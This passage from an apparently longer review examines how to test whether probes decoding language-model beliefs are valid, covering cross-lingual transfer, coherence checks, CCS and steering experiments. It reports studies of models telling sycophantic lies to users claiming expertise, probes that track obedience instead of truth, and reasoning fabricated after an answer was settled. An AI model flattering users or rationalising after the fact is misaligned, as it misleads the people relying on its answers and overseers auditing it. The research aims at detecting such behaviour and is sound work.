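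Because each language had its own probe, these scores show that the information is present in every language, but not that it lies along the same direction. A second experiment suggests that the direction often differs between languages. Ahmad and colleagues used 750 claims in English and another language to calculate the shift and rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. They applied this correction at up to three layers while the model ran, without changing its weights. In Arabic, the AUROC of the smallest model's verdicts rose from 0.523 to 0.841.

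A rotation preserves the distances between activations, so it can't add information about which claims are true. Most likely, the information was already there, but in an orientation that the model's output stage could not use. When the researchers mismatched the claims before calculating the rotation, performance fell well below that of the uncorrected models, so not just any rotation would have worked.

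An English probe could fail on an Arabic sentence even if the model has the same belief in both languages, so a failure in translation counts less against a reading than a failure on an English paraphrase. Success in translation is also stronger evidence for the reading than success on a paraphrase, because hardly any of the words are the same.

Haller and colleagues, however, found that translation into French and Spanish damaged the readings more than its effect on the text's predictability would suggest, even though they retrained their probes. The set-up might explain the difference. Ahmad and colleagues asked the model for a verdict and read the activations where it was about to answer, while Haller and colleagues used bare statements. Asking the model to judge a sentence changes the activations considerably, so the two groups may have measured rather different things.

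*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested probes on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that is common in online messages. Singh made artificial Hinglish by replacing some of the content words in Hindi texts with English ones. Probes trained on Hindi or English transferred to it with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.99, and the Hindi probes always did better than the English ones.

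These probes detected whether a model's answer was faithful to a passage, not whether a statement was true. Singh labelled an answer faithful if enough of its words matched a reference answer, so a correct answer in the wrong language would have been labelled unfaithful. This may well have happened, since one model's rate of faithful answers fell from 61% in English to under 1% in Hindi and Hinglish. If so, a probe might have scored well partly by detecting the language of the answer.

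### One truth direction or many?

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these successes and failures. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that a single boundary separates true from false across tasks. Others have argued that models have several distinct notions of truth, because probes often fail to transfer and their directions can be almost at right angles.

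In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) think both sides are partly right. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one type had AUROCs above 0.95 on that type and transferred well to the other four.

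They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. They asked the model a science or maths question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. Probes trained on the ordinary statements detected these lies with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

In another unusual training set, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers labelled true statements as lies because they went against what the user had asked for. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is worse than guessing (0.5). This suggests that the probe had partly learned whether statements were true, but with the sign reversed.

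But when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the types of statement and lie together, it did well on all of them. They infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on one type is often not enough to find it. They also found directions that work for only one type. To do this, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. These were accurate on their own type and close to guessing on the others. On this view, a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, and a probe trained on a single type picks up some mixture of them. (In a separate steering experiment, the specific directions influenced the model's answers more helpfully than the general one.)

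Ying and colleagues could explain nearly all of the pattern of transfer with a measure of how similar two probes are. The ordinary measure, the cosine of the angle between their weights, counts every dimension equally, although activations vary a lot along some dimensions and hardly at all along others. They weighted each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

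Here *a* and *b* are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. Suppose the weights are (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is −0.92, so the probes look almost opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, the weighted similarity is 0.995. The second dimension hardly affects any score, so the two probes rank sentences in almost the same order.

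The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test sentences, which helps explain the result. If one probe is nearly perfect on those sentences, another whose scores closely match it must also do well. An auditor can't use the measure to find out whether a probe will work on forecasts about lead, because that would require a second probe already trained on such forecasts, with labels that nobody has.

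The joint probe's success doesn't settle the argument either. Suppose a model represents truth about cities along one dimension and truth about medicine along another, unrelated dimension. A probe that adds the two will work on both subjects, provided each dimension stays near zero when the other is in use. It will look general but fail on a third subject that uses a third dimension. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar possibility, that the general directions might be combinations of specific ones.

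Success on subjects left out of training would support the claim that there is a universal direction, and there is some evidence of this kind. Ying and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly across tasks. Sceptics can reply that sycophantic lies would have gone undetected if nobody had thought to include them. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that are as varied as possible, and warn that new kinds of deception may still be missed.

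Whether the auditor's probe has found a universal direction matters more to the town than whether one exists. Training the probe on many subjects makes it more likely to have found one. The most useful evidence would come from excluding whole groups of forecasts with known outcomes from training, such as forecasts about other chemicals or other kinds of infrastructure, and testing whether the probe still works on them.

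### Statements the model knows nothing about

A reading might also be stable when the model has no belief about the statement, because most probes place every statement somewhere between true and false.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested 16 models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model could have learned whether that is true. The researchers let ordinary two-way probes abstain when a statement didn't clearly belong to either class, but the probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false.

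Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained probes with a third class, "neither", which did much better, and found that the direction for "true" was not the exact opposite of the direction for "false". This suggests that the model doesn't represent truth on a single scale, so a low score from an ordinary probe may just mean that the model has no support for the statement, rather than that it represents the statement as false.

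Invented statements are an imperfect stand-in for ignorance, because a model might detect that a name is made up, which cannot happen with a real town whose pipes are undocumented. But an auditor can still use them as a simple control by running the same set of paraphrases on statements about invented chemicals and invented effects. If those readings are just as confident and stable, the stability of the reading about lead is no evidence that the model has a belief about lead.

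### What a stable reading rules out

A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. Suppose a correct reading would pass a good set of paraphrases and negations 95% of the time, while a reading based on surface wording would pass 20% of the time. If the auditor starts with even odds between the two, a pass raises the probability of the correct reading to 83%, but a failure lowers it to 6%. (The figures are invented.)

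A failure counts for less when a correct reading was also likely to fail. An English probe applied to Arabic might fail 40% of the time even when the English reading is right. If the rival has the same 20% chance of passing, a failure would lower the probability that the reading is right only from 50% to 33%. A failure is also evidence against the reading, not the belief. The model may well expect lead to rise even if the probe uses the wrong direction to detect that expectation, as happened when the probe trained on short lists of cities was applied to longer ones.

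Passing these tests is weaker evidence against the other rival explanations, and rewording does little to rule some of them out. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests in which a probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks a rival property would give opposite readings. In one, they asked the model for a sum and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones, so a probe that tracks obedience would score the wrong answer higher. In another, the earlier part of the prompt rewarded false answers, making a false answer more likely than a true one. A third gave the model a character who privately believed something false. All eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts and on answers that conflicted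 with instructions, passed all three.

Paraphrasing would probably have missed these faults, because true sentences are often more likely than false ones and generally remain so when reworded. An auditor can expose some of these rival explanations by keeping the sentence fixed and changing the setting. In the town example, the same question could come from a worried councillor, a councillor who is sure the chemical is safe, and someone with no stated opinion. If the reading changes to match the councillor's opinion, it probably tracks what the user believes. If it stays the same, that explanation becomes much less plausible. It would still be worth checking that the councillors' opinions had some effect on the model's answers, since otherwise the test may have been too weak.

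These tests are much worse at ruling out that a probe tracks what a human judge would say. Bao and colleagues say that truth probes are likely to capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted human beliefs. Ying and colleagues' five types of statement leave the same possibility open. Their probes transferred to "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which any informed reader would accept as true in the story, but which isn't a fact about the world in the way that the boiling point of water is. An engineer who thinks the new chemical will raise lead levels will think so in English and in French, will reject the negated sentence, and won't change their mind because a councillor is worried. A probe that tracked what such an engineer would say could therefore pass all of these tests, however many paraphrases the auditor wrote.

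## Logical and probabilistic coherence among decoded beliefs

Coherence checks compare readings of different claims, whereas rewording tests compare versions of the same claim. If a reader gives "this change will raise lead levels within a year" a probability of 0.6, that limits the probabilities it can consistently give to many other statements, such as "lead will rise and the council will issue a warning". An auditor can check whether the reader stays within these limits without knowing whether lead levels will rise.

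Three rules cover most cases. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. A conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. The probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. For example, if the probability that lead rises is 0.6, and the probability of a warning if lead rises is 0.5, the probability of both must be 0.3.

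### A sure loss

According to a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a set of probabilities breaks these rules exactly when someone could bet against it and win whatever happens. Such a set of bets is a *Dutch book*. Suppose a reader decodes these probabilities from the town's model:

| Statement | Decoded probability |
|---|---|
| Lead will rise | 0.60 |
| Lead will rise and the council will issue a warning | 0.45 |
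| Lead will rise and the council will not issue a warning | 0.35 |

The second and third statements split "lead will rise" into two mutually exclusive cases, so their probabilities should add up to 0.60, but they add up to 0.80. None of the three statements looks odd on its own, and neither conjunction is more probable than "lead will rise".

If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays £1 when its statement comes true, a bettor can buy the "lead will rise" ticket for 60p, sell the other two for 45p and 35p, and end up 20p ahead whatever happens. If lead rises, the bettor collects £1 on the first ticket and pays out £1 on one of the others, depending on whether the council issues a warning. If lead doesn't rise, no ticket pays.

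The size of the sure win measures how incoherent the numbers are. Here it is 6.7p per ticket, and making the three numbers coherent would require moving at least one of them by at least 6.7 percentage points. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that the sure win per ticket and this minimum change are always equal if the bettor chooses the best bets. The calculation doesn't identify which of the three numbers is wrong.

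### Searching for truth with coherence alone

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) used coherence to find a truth direction. Its method, *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), needs only yes-or-no questions, without the answers. It adds "Yes" to each question to make one text and "No" to make another, and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.

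A linear probe turns the two sets of activations into p⁺, the probability that "Yes" is correct, and p⁻, the probability that "No" is correct. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add to 1. A useless probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises probes that give neither answer a low probability. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

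Across ten datasets and five models, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When a prompt began with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The loss doesn't show which end of the probe means "true", because a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. The researchers therefore used whichever labelling of the two ends gave the higher accuracy.

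Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy this kind of consistency, but the theorem by Farquhar and colleagues shows that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, suppose someone asks whether the new chemical will raise lead levels in each of four towns, and a probe responds only to whether the town's name begins with a letter from A to M.

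| Town | Correct answer | Name begins with A–M? | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashford | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dunmore | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oakley | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Westbury | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe has the best possible loss but gets two of four answers right, which is no better than guessing. The loss only compares the two answers to the same question, so it doesn't depend on how the probe chooses between them.

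The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. To test whether it would, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50% for CCS and two other unsupervised methods. Many of the CCS probes had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In a subtler version of the Alice experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic and, because she disliked capitalism, always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and nearly half of them predicted Alice's answers about companies rather than the correct ones.

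The coherence requirement may have contributed little to the original CCS results. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons (2023) that a method without this requirement is 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. That method takes the direction along which the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations varies most. Both methods seem to find the most prominent feature, which in ordinary datasets is often truth.

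### What happens on less convenient data

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual datasets make these methods look better than they are. In those datasets, truth is often the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They tested CCS, a probe trained on easy comparisons of numbers, the direction of greatest variation, and several ways of prompting a model for its verdict, including one in which the model labels its own examples over several rounds. For comparison, they also included probes and prompts that had the correct labels.

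The first dataset contained features more prominent than truth. As noted earlier, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points on this dataset when a character endorsed one of two maths solutions. The loss was usually less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when the tense changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the size of the loss depends on how prominent the distracting feature is to the model. Similarly, when the question in the prompt was whether a comment from a news site was sexually explicit, nearly every method sorted the comments at least as much by whether they were toxic.

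Unbalanced training data had mixed effects. The researchers trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 1% or none were malicious, and tested whether they could rank safe sequences above malicious ones. Only the probe trained on number comparisons instead of these sequences had an AUROC above 0.75, scoring 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. On maths problems, CCS did worse than usual when all its training solutions were correct but, surprisingly, as well as usual or better when all were wrong.

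To test questions with no correct answer, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the value judgements scores in the middle. The researchers calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from variation among the maths solutions, which would be 50% if a method scored both kinds of statement in the same way. Every method that lacked the correct labels stayed below 60%, although some had AUROCs above 0.8 on the maths. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture was artificial, and some methods partly sorted the statements by source dataset.

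They also tried two remedies: combining the outputs of 128 or 256 probes, and training a probe on both the CCS loss and labelled easy questions. These sometimes helped. Some of the combined probes, the exception noted earlier, sorted political statements more by truth than by political leaning. But neither remedy was reliable across all the datasets.

All three problems could affect the town. The council's stated fears might be more prominent in the activations than the model's own expectation. Most past changes to water treatment were presumably harmless, so a training set based on them would be unbalanced. And "the change is worth the risk" has no factual answer, but a probe would still score it. The method could therefore fail here without anyone noticing, a risk that Canavan and colleagues call *silent failure*. Their example is using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law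 in ways that people wouldn't notice, where good results on standard benchmarks could give false reassurance.

### Pairs of opposed statements

Coherence can be more useful as a check on a probe than as a way to find one. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained CCS probes on 16 models, then checked a kind of consistency that CCS does not train for. They used pairs of opposed statements, one harmful and one safe, such as a stereotype and its denial. Adding "Yes" and "No" to each gives four readings. One of their measures, the *contradiction index*, is

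p(A, yes) × p(B, yes) + p(A, no) × p(B, no),

where A and B are the two statements. It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe accepts A with probability 0.92 and B with probability 0.14, and each statement's two readings add up to 1, the index is about 0.20. If it accepts them with probabilities 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77.

This check would catch the probe that responds to the names of towns. That probe would output "yes" for both "lead will rise in Ashford" and "lead will not rise in Ashford", so its contradiction index would be 1, the worst possible score if each statement's readings add up to 1.

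Sadiekh and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, the index differed by only 0.073 on average between pairs with "not" and a mixed set that included freely worded opposites, but by 0.322 between pairs with "not" and pairs with "ttt". The scores therefore seem to depend on the meaning of "not" rather than on the presence of an extra word. Models trained to follow instructions contradicted themselves less.

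But a low index doesn't show which statement the model accepts. In a simulated example from Sadiekh and colleagues, a probe that firmly accepts the safe statement has an index of 0.17, and one that firmly accepts the harmful statement has an index of 0.20. The index also counts uncertainty as partial contradiction. If a model gives lead an even chance of rising, all four readings should be 0.5 and the index will be 0.5, although the probabilities are coherent. For forecasts, it would be better to check whether the probabilities of the two statements add to 1.

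### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Coherence would be most valuable for forecasts if more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether they are, using forecasters built from eight models of the time, including GPT-4o. The researchers took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, generated logically related ones, and asked each forecaster about them separately. They checked the answers against ten consistency rules and compared the violations with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known.

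| Rule | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities fit | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Statement and negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive correlation means forecasters with fewer violations tended to be more accurate. The conditional rule may work better because it is harder to satisfy by accident. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation rule. It fails the conditional rule, though, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

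Some of the correlation is probably due to general ability, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a forecaster's answers to related questions to make them more coherent. The forecaster then broke the chosen rules less often, but its accuracy and its performance on other rules did not reliably improve. So coherence may be a sign of good forecasting only in models that haven't been trained for it. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers can compare forecasters' coherence now.

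Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models on stock returns. For each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, they asked each model for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a large fall the next day, each in a separate conversation. They calculated the largest sure win per unit staked that a bettor could make against those probabilities. It ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 0.199 for the least coherent. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models very similarly (rank correlation 0.91).

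Because the measure needs no outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to forecasts of a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years later. The sure win was 0.0080 at two years, 0.0070 at five and 0.0077 at ten, about three to four times the next-day figure for GPT-OSS-120B. Nobody can tell whether these forecasts are also less accurate until those days arrive.

Adding the irrelevant note "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and some such notes increased the sure win about tenfold. When the researchers asked about all 14 events at once, the incoherence almost disappeared, presumably because the model could make its answers fit together. An auditor checking whether separate readings are coherent should therefore take them in separate conversations.

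The rate of violations also depends on which rule is tested. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five recent models broke the conjunction rule in 0% to 10% of English cases, but put probabilities in the wrong order in 28% to 33% of cases that tested whether they rose or fell correctly with the size of a dose. The conjunction rule is famous because people often break it, so models may have learned to handle that test. For the town, less familiar checks may be more informative, such as whether "lead will exceed 15 parts per billion" is ever given a higher probability than "lead will exceed 10".

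### From stated to decoded probabilities

These forecasting studies used probabilities that models had written down. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs. The gap between the two may be modest for capable models. Smolin and Wilder found that, in the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of a degree of belief inferred from many answers and decisions, though it provided much less in weaker models. But they inferred those beliefs from behaviour, and decoding beliefs from activations introduces other problems.

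The decoder's scores have to be probabilities, and even a perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee that. If the scores only rank sentences, adding them together tests very little. An auditor would first have to adjust the scores using questions with known answers, so that about 70% of statements scored at 0.7 were true, and then assume that the same adjustment worked for forecasts about water.

The decoding method also has to work on conjunctions and conditionals. Probes often do badly on sentences that combine several facts, so a violation of the conjunction rule may only show that the probe can't read conjunctions. For conditionals, the auditor could put the condition in the prompt and read the statement after it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studied truth probes in roughly this way. The probes' readings generally changed in response to earlier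 sentences that supported or contradicted a statement, but they often also changed in response to sentences that shouldn't have affected its truth.

The method used to extract a probability can itself create incoherence. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not apply. When they calculated the two answers from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as its next word, the sum fell short of 1 by 0.264 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases. When they asked the same model to write down its probabilities, the sum exceeded 1 by 0.054. If both methods measured the same underlying belief, at least one of them distorted it.

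The same researchers sent each question twice to another system, Jev, to measure how much its answers varied by chance. Jev's violations were about five times as large as chance variation would produce. An auditor should likewise repeat readings before treating a small gap as a contradiction.

A coherence test can also be uninformative because the probe was trained or built to pass it. CCS trains probes to make the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1, so we should expect them to do so. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, trained probes that output a probability for each of five possible values, and these add up to 1 by construction. Their study used a more demanding test of whether the decoded beliefs changed correctly as evidence came in.

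In one task, a model recommends flights to a user over five rounds and sees which flight the user prefers each time. A simple program can calculate exactly what an ideal reasoner should believe about the user's preferences after each round. In a model trained on the ideal reasoner's recommendations, the beliefs decoded by probes on the middle layers were fairly close to the ideal ones and, as they should be, unaffected by the order of the evidence. A model trained on the user's actual choices showed the same pattern more weakly. But more accurate decoded beliefs didn't predict choices closer to the ideal ones, so accurate decoding didn't guarantee that the model was acting on the decoded beliefs.

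The town has no program that can calculate the ideal belief about lead, but the auditor could still check which way the probability of a rise moves when the prompt changes. It should go up if the prompt adds that the pipes are made of lead, and down if the prompt adds that they are plastic.

### Coherent readings of the wrong thing

The value of a passed coherence check depends heavily on the rival explanation. Suppose a correct reader would pass a demanding set of checks 80% of the time, and a reader that responds to something arbitrary, such as the names of towns, would pass 5% of the time. A pass then raises the probability of the correct reading from 50% to 94%. But if the rival is a reader that tracks what a competent engineer would say, it might pass 75% of the time, and the same result raises the probability only to 52%. (These figures are invented.)

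Adding more rules would not solve this. Farquhar and colleagues predict that better consistency checks will exclude silly features like "Banana", but not the beliefs of people whom the model can simulate, because those beliefs are roughly consistent too. A model trained on internet text would benefit from representing the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Fiction causes the same problem. In a story where the new chemical is harmless, "lead will rise" is false, "lead will not rise" is true and the council has no reason to issue a warning. These answers are consistent with each other, so a probe that reads what is true in the story would pass every check.

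Human judgement has biases that might help to expose a reader that tracks it. Li, He and Li describe a psychological theory that predicts that people's probabilities for a statement and its negation will add up to about 1, but that their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities will add up to more than 1. If a reader's probabilities for "lead will rise", "lead will fall" and "lead will stay the same" add up to 1.2, it may be tracking a human judge. But the model's own beliefs may have the same bias, learned from human writing. Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average.

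A more direct approach, as with the human simulator, is to look for cases where the rival candidates give different answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes fitted only on conversations in which a model gave the answer its instructions prescribed, so the data couldn't distinguish truth from the prescribed answer. When the researchers used labelled examples in which the two differed, a probe recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.

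If the probabilities about lead fail a coherence check, the water engineer knows that at least one needs correcting, whether the error comes from the reader or the model. But the auditor can't conclude that the model doesn't hold these beliefs, because models, like people, may hold inconsistent beliefs. The auditor could repeat the check on settled questions of similar difficulty. If the reader's outputs are coherent there, the contradiction about lead more likely comes from the model.

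## Steering a decoded belief and checking what follows

Rewording and coherence tests compare a probe's readings with one another, so they can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. Later layers may respond to only some of the activations they receive. Suppose one activation is high whenever a sentence is true, but no later layer uses it. A probe on that activation would be accurate, yet removing the activation wouldn't change the model's advice. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes such readable but unused representations as possibly "epiphenomenal", and argues that decoding and steering together make a stricter test than either alone.

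### Steering, erasure and patching

Researchers have three main ways to test for use. One is steering, which can be written as

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the list of activations, d is a direction of length 1, and α is the strength of the push. In *erasure*, they remove whatever part of the activations lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

If h is (2, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), the activations have a component of 2 along d. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises that component to 5, while erasure gives (0.8, −0.6) and reduces it to 0. *Activation patching* replaces the activations at one point with those the same model computed there for a different input. The edits to decoded Othello boards were interventions of this general kind, and a rules engine scored the results.

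Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used patching to find where a model stores the truth of a statement. They gave Llama-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They pasted in activations from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Patching moved the answer at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the position just before the answer. The name probably carries the identity of the city, and the last position already contains the answer. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the end of the statement holds its truth value, so they steered there.

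They scaled each direction so that, according to its probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They tested directions learned from other subjects on statements about Spanish words, using a score of 0 for no effect and 1 for a complete switch. For example, suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. If steering raises the first figure to 0.4, the score is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. These are the results for making false statements count as true:

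| Training text | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| The same, plus their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The last column uses a simpler direction, which runs from the average activation on false (or unlikely) examples to the average on true (or likely) ones. The probes trained on true and false statements all classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not predict how differently they would steer.

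The difference comes partly from geometry. Suppose truth changes only the first of two activations, while something irrelevant, such as sentence length, moves both together. The most accurate linear probe gives the second activation a negative weight, because subtracting it cancels the noise that length adds to the first. If the two activations vary equally and their noise has a correlation of 0.8, the weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). Steering along these weights pushes the second activation down, even though truth doesn't affect it. The difference between the average activations for true and false sentences is proportional to (1, 0), so steering along it changes only the first activation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives this result for a standard type of linear probe.

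The bottom row of the table suggests that a push that makes a model answer "TRUE" might work through likelihood rather than truth. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than guessing on some sets of true and false statements, yet the difference of averages from the same text steered well. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish test set, which may explain why the steering worked.

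### What to compare a push with

Any large enough change to the activations will change the output somehow, so steering experiments need controls. Researchers usually compare steering along the decoded direction with steering by the same amount along random directions, or along directions at right angles to it.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Inference-Time Intervention*, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained probes on LLaMA-7B's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, and steered the 48 heads where probes were most accurate. At each head they added ασθ, where α sets the steering strength, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along the steering direction, and θ is that direction. Their main score multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share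 of informative ones, because a model that answers every question with "I have no comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness alone.

LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% when steered with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the difference of averages. Only part of the gain came from better answers. In Vicuna, a model trained to follow instructions, steering raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. These figures imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

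The random control also disturbed the model less than the difference of averages did. Both moved activations by the same number of standard deviations, but the random control changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text much less (a divergence of 0.02, compared with 0.27). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* instead adjusts each push until it changes predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. This is a fairer comparison, although two pushes that affect neutral text equally may still disrupt a particular task to different degrees.

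### Three recent experiments

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, applied three causal tests to directions learned from TruthfulQA. Steering Qwen2-7B against the direction for correct answers raised its error rate from 56% to 61%, and steering along it lowered the rate to 52%. The difference between the two steered rates was 9.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random directions and 0.3 for a direction at right angles to the learned one. Five other models showed the same pattern. The effect is modest, but it is hard to attribute to merely disturbing the model, because the control directions changed the error rate much less.

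In five models, erasing the direction reduced the reader's AUROC from 0.80–0.97 to about 0.5. Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary for detection, but this result concerns only the reader, and the model might answer just as well without the direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) measured how erasure affected a model's answers to medical questions and found that accuracy fell by 3.6 points. This drop is hard to interpret because most of the erased signal overlapped with activity that the model needed for the task in general.

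The third test measured how many dimensions the effect depends on. Cho and colleagues searched for a small set of dimensions that would flip the verdict when swapped between a correct and an incorrect answer. The best sets had one to five dimensions, so steering along a single direction may move only part of a belief. Cho and colleagues ran all these causal tests on the same kind of data they had used to find the directions, so the results don't show that such a direction would affect forecasts about lead.

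Ying and colleagues tested their directions on 1,024 new factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering Llama-8B changed the gap between the two log-probabilities. Directions specific to one type of truth shifted the gap towards the correct answer by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction shifted it the other way by 0.07, which lowers those odds by about 7%. The specific directions helped most when the model already favoured the correct answer and did little when it favoured the wrong one.

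Ying and colleagues suggest that the model may use only the specific directions that the general one combines. Alternatively, their general direction may have done badly on factual questions because it also contained information about flattering the user. Either way, an auditor who trains a probe on many subjects to make its readings more reliable may get a worse direction for steering.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) decoded answers that models had apparently settled on before writing their reasoning. They gave five models yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and read the activations just before the reasoning began. These readings predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. On logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally helped the models more, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.88.

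Steering along the decoded direction often flipped the model's answer. Sometimes the model also invented facts to fit the new answer, writing in one example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases its reasoning stayed correct but its conclusion no longer followed. Steering equally hard at right angles to the decoded direction also flipped answers, up to about half the time. Cox and colleagues point out that random guessing on a yes-or-no task would flip about half the answers too, so a flip rate of 40% or 50% could simply mean that the model had stopped working properly. The decoded direction flipped answers more often than these controls in every case, and the difference was clearest in the larger models, which were less affected by the controls. But steering rarely changed the answers of a model trained specifically to reason.

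### Accurate readers of unused directions

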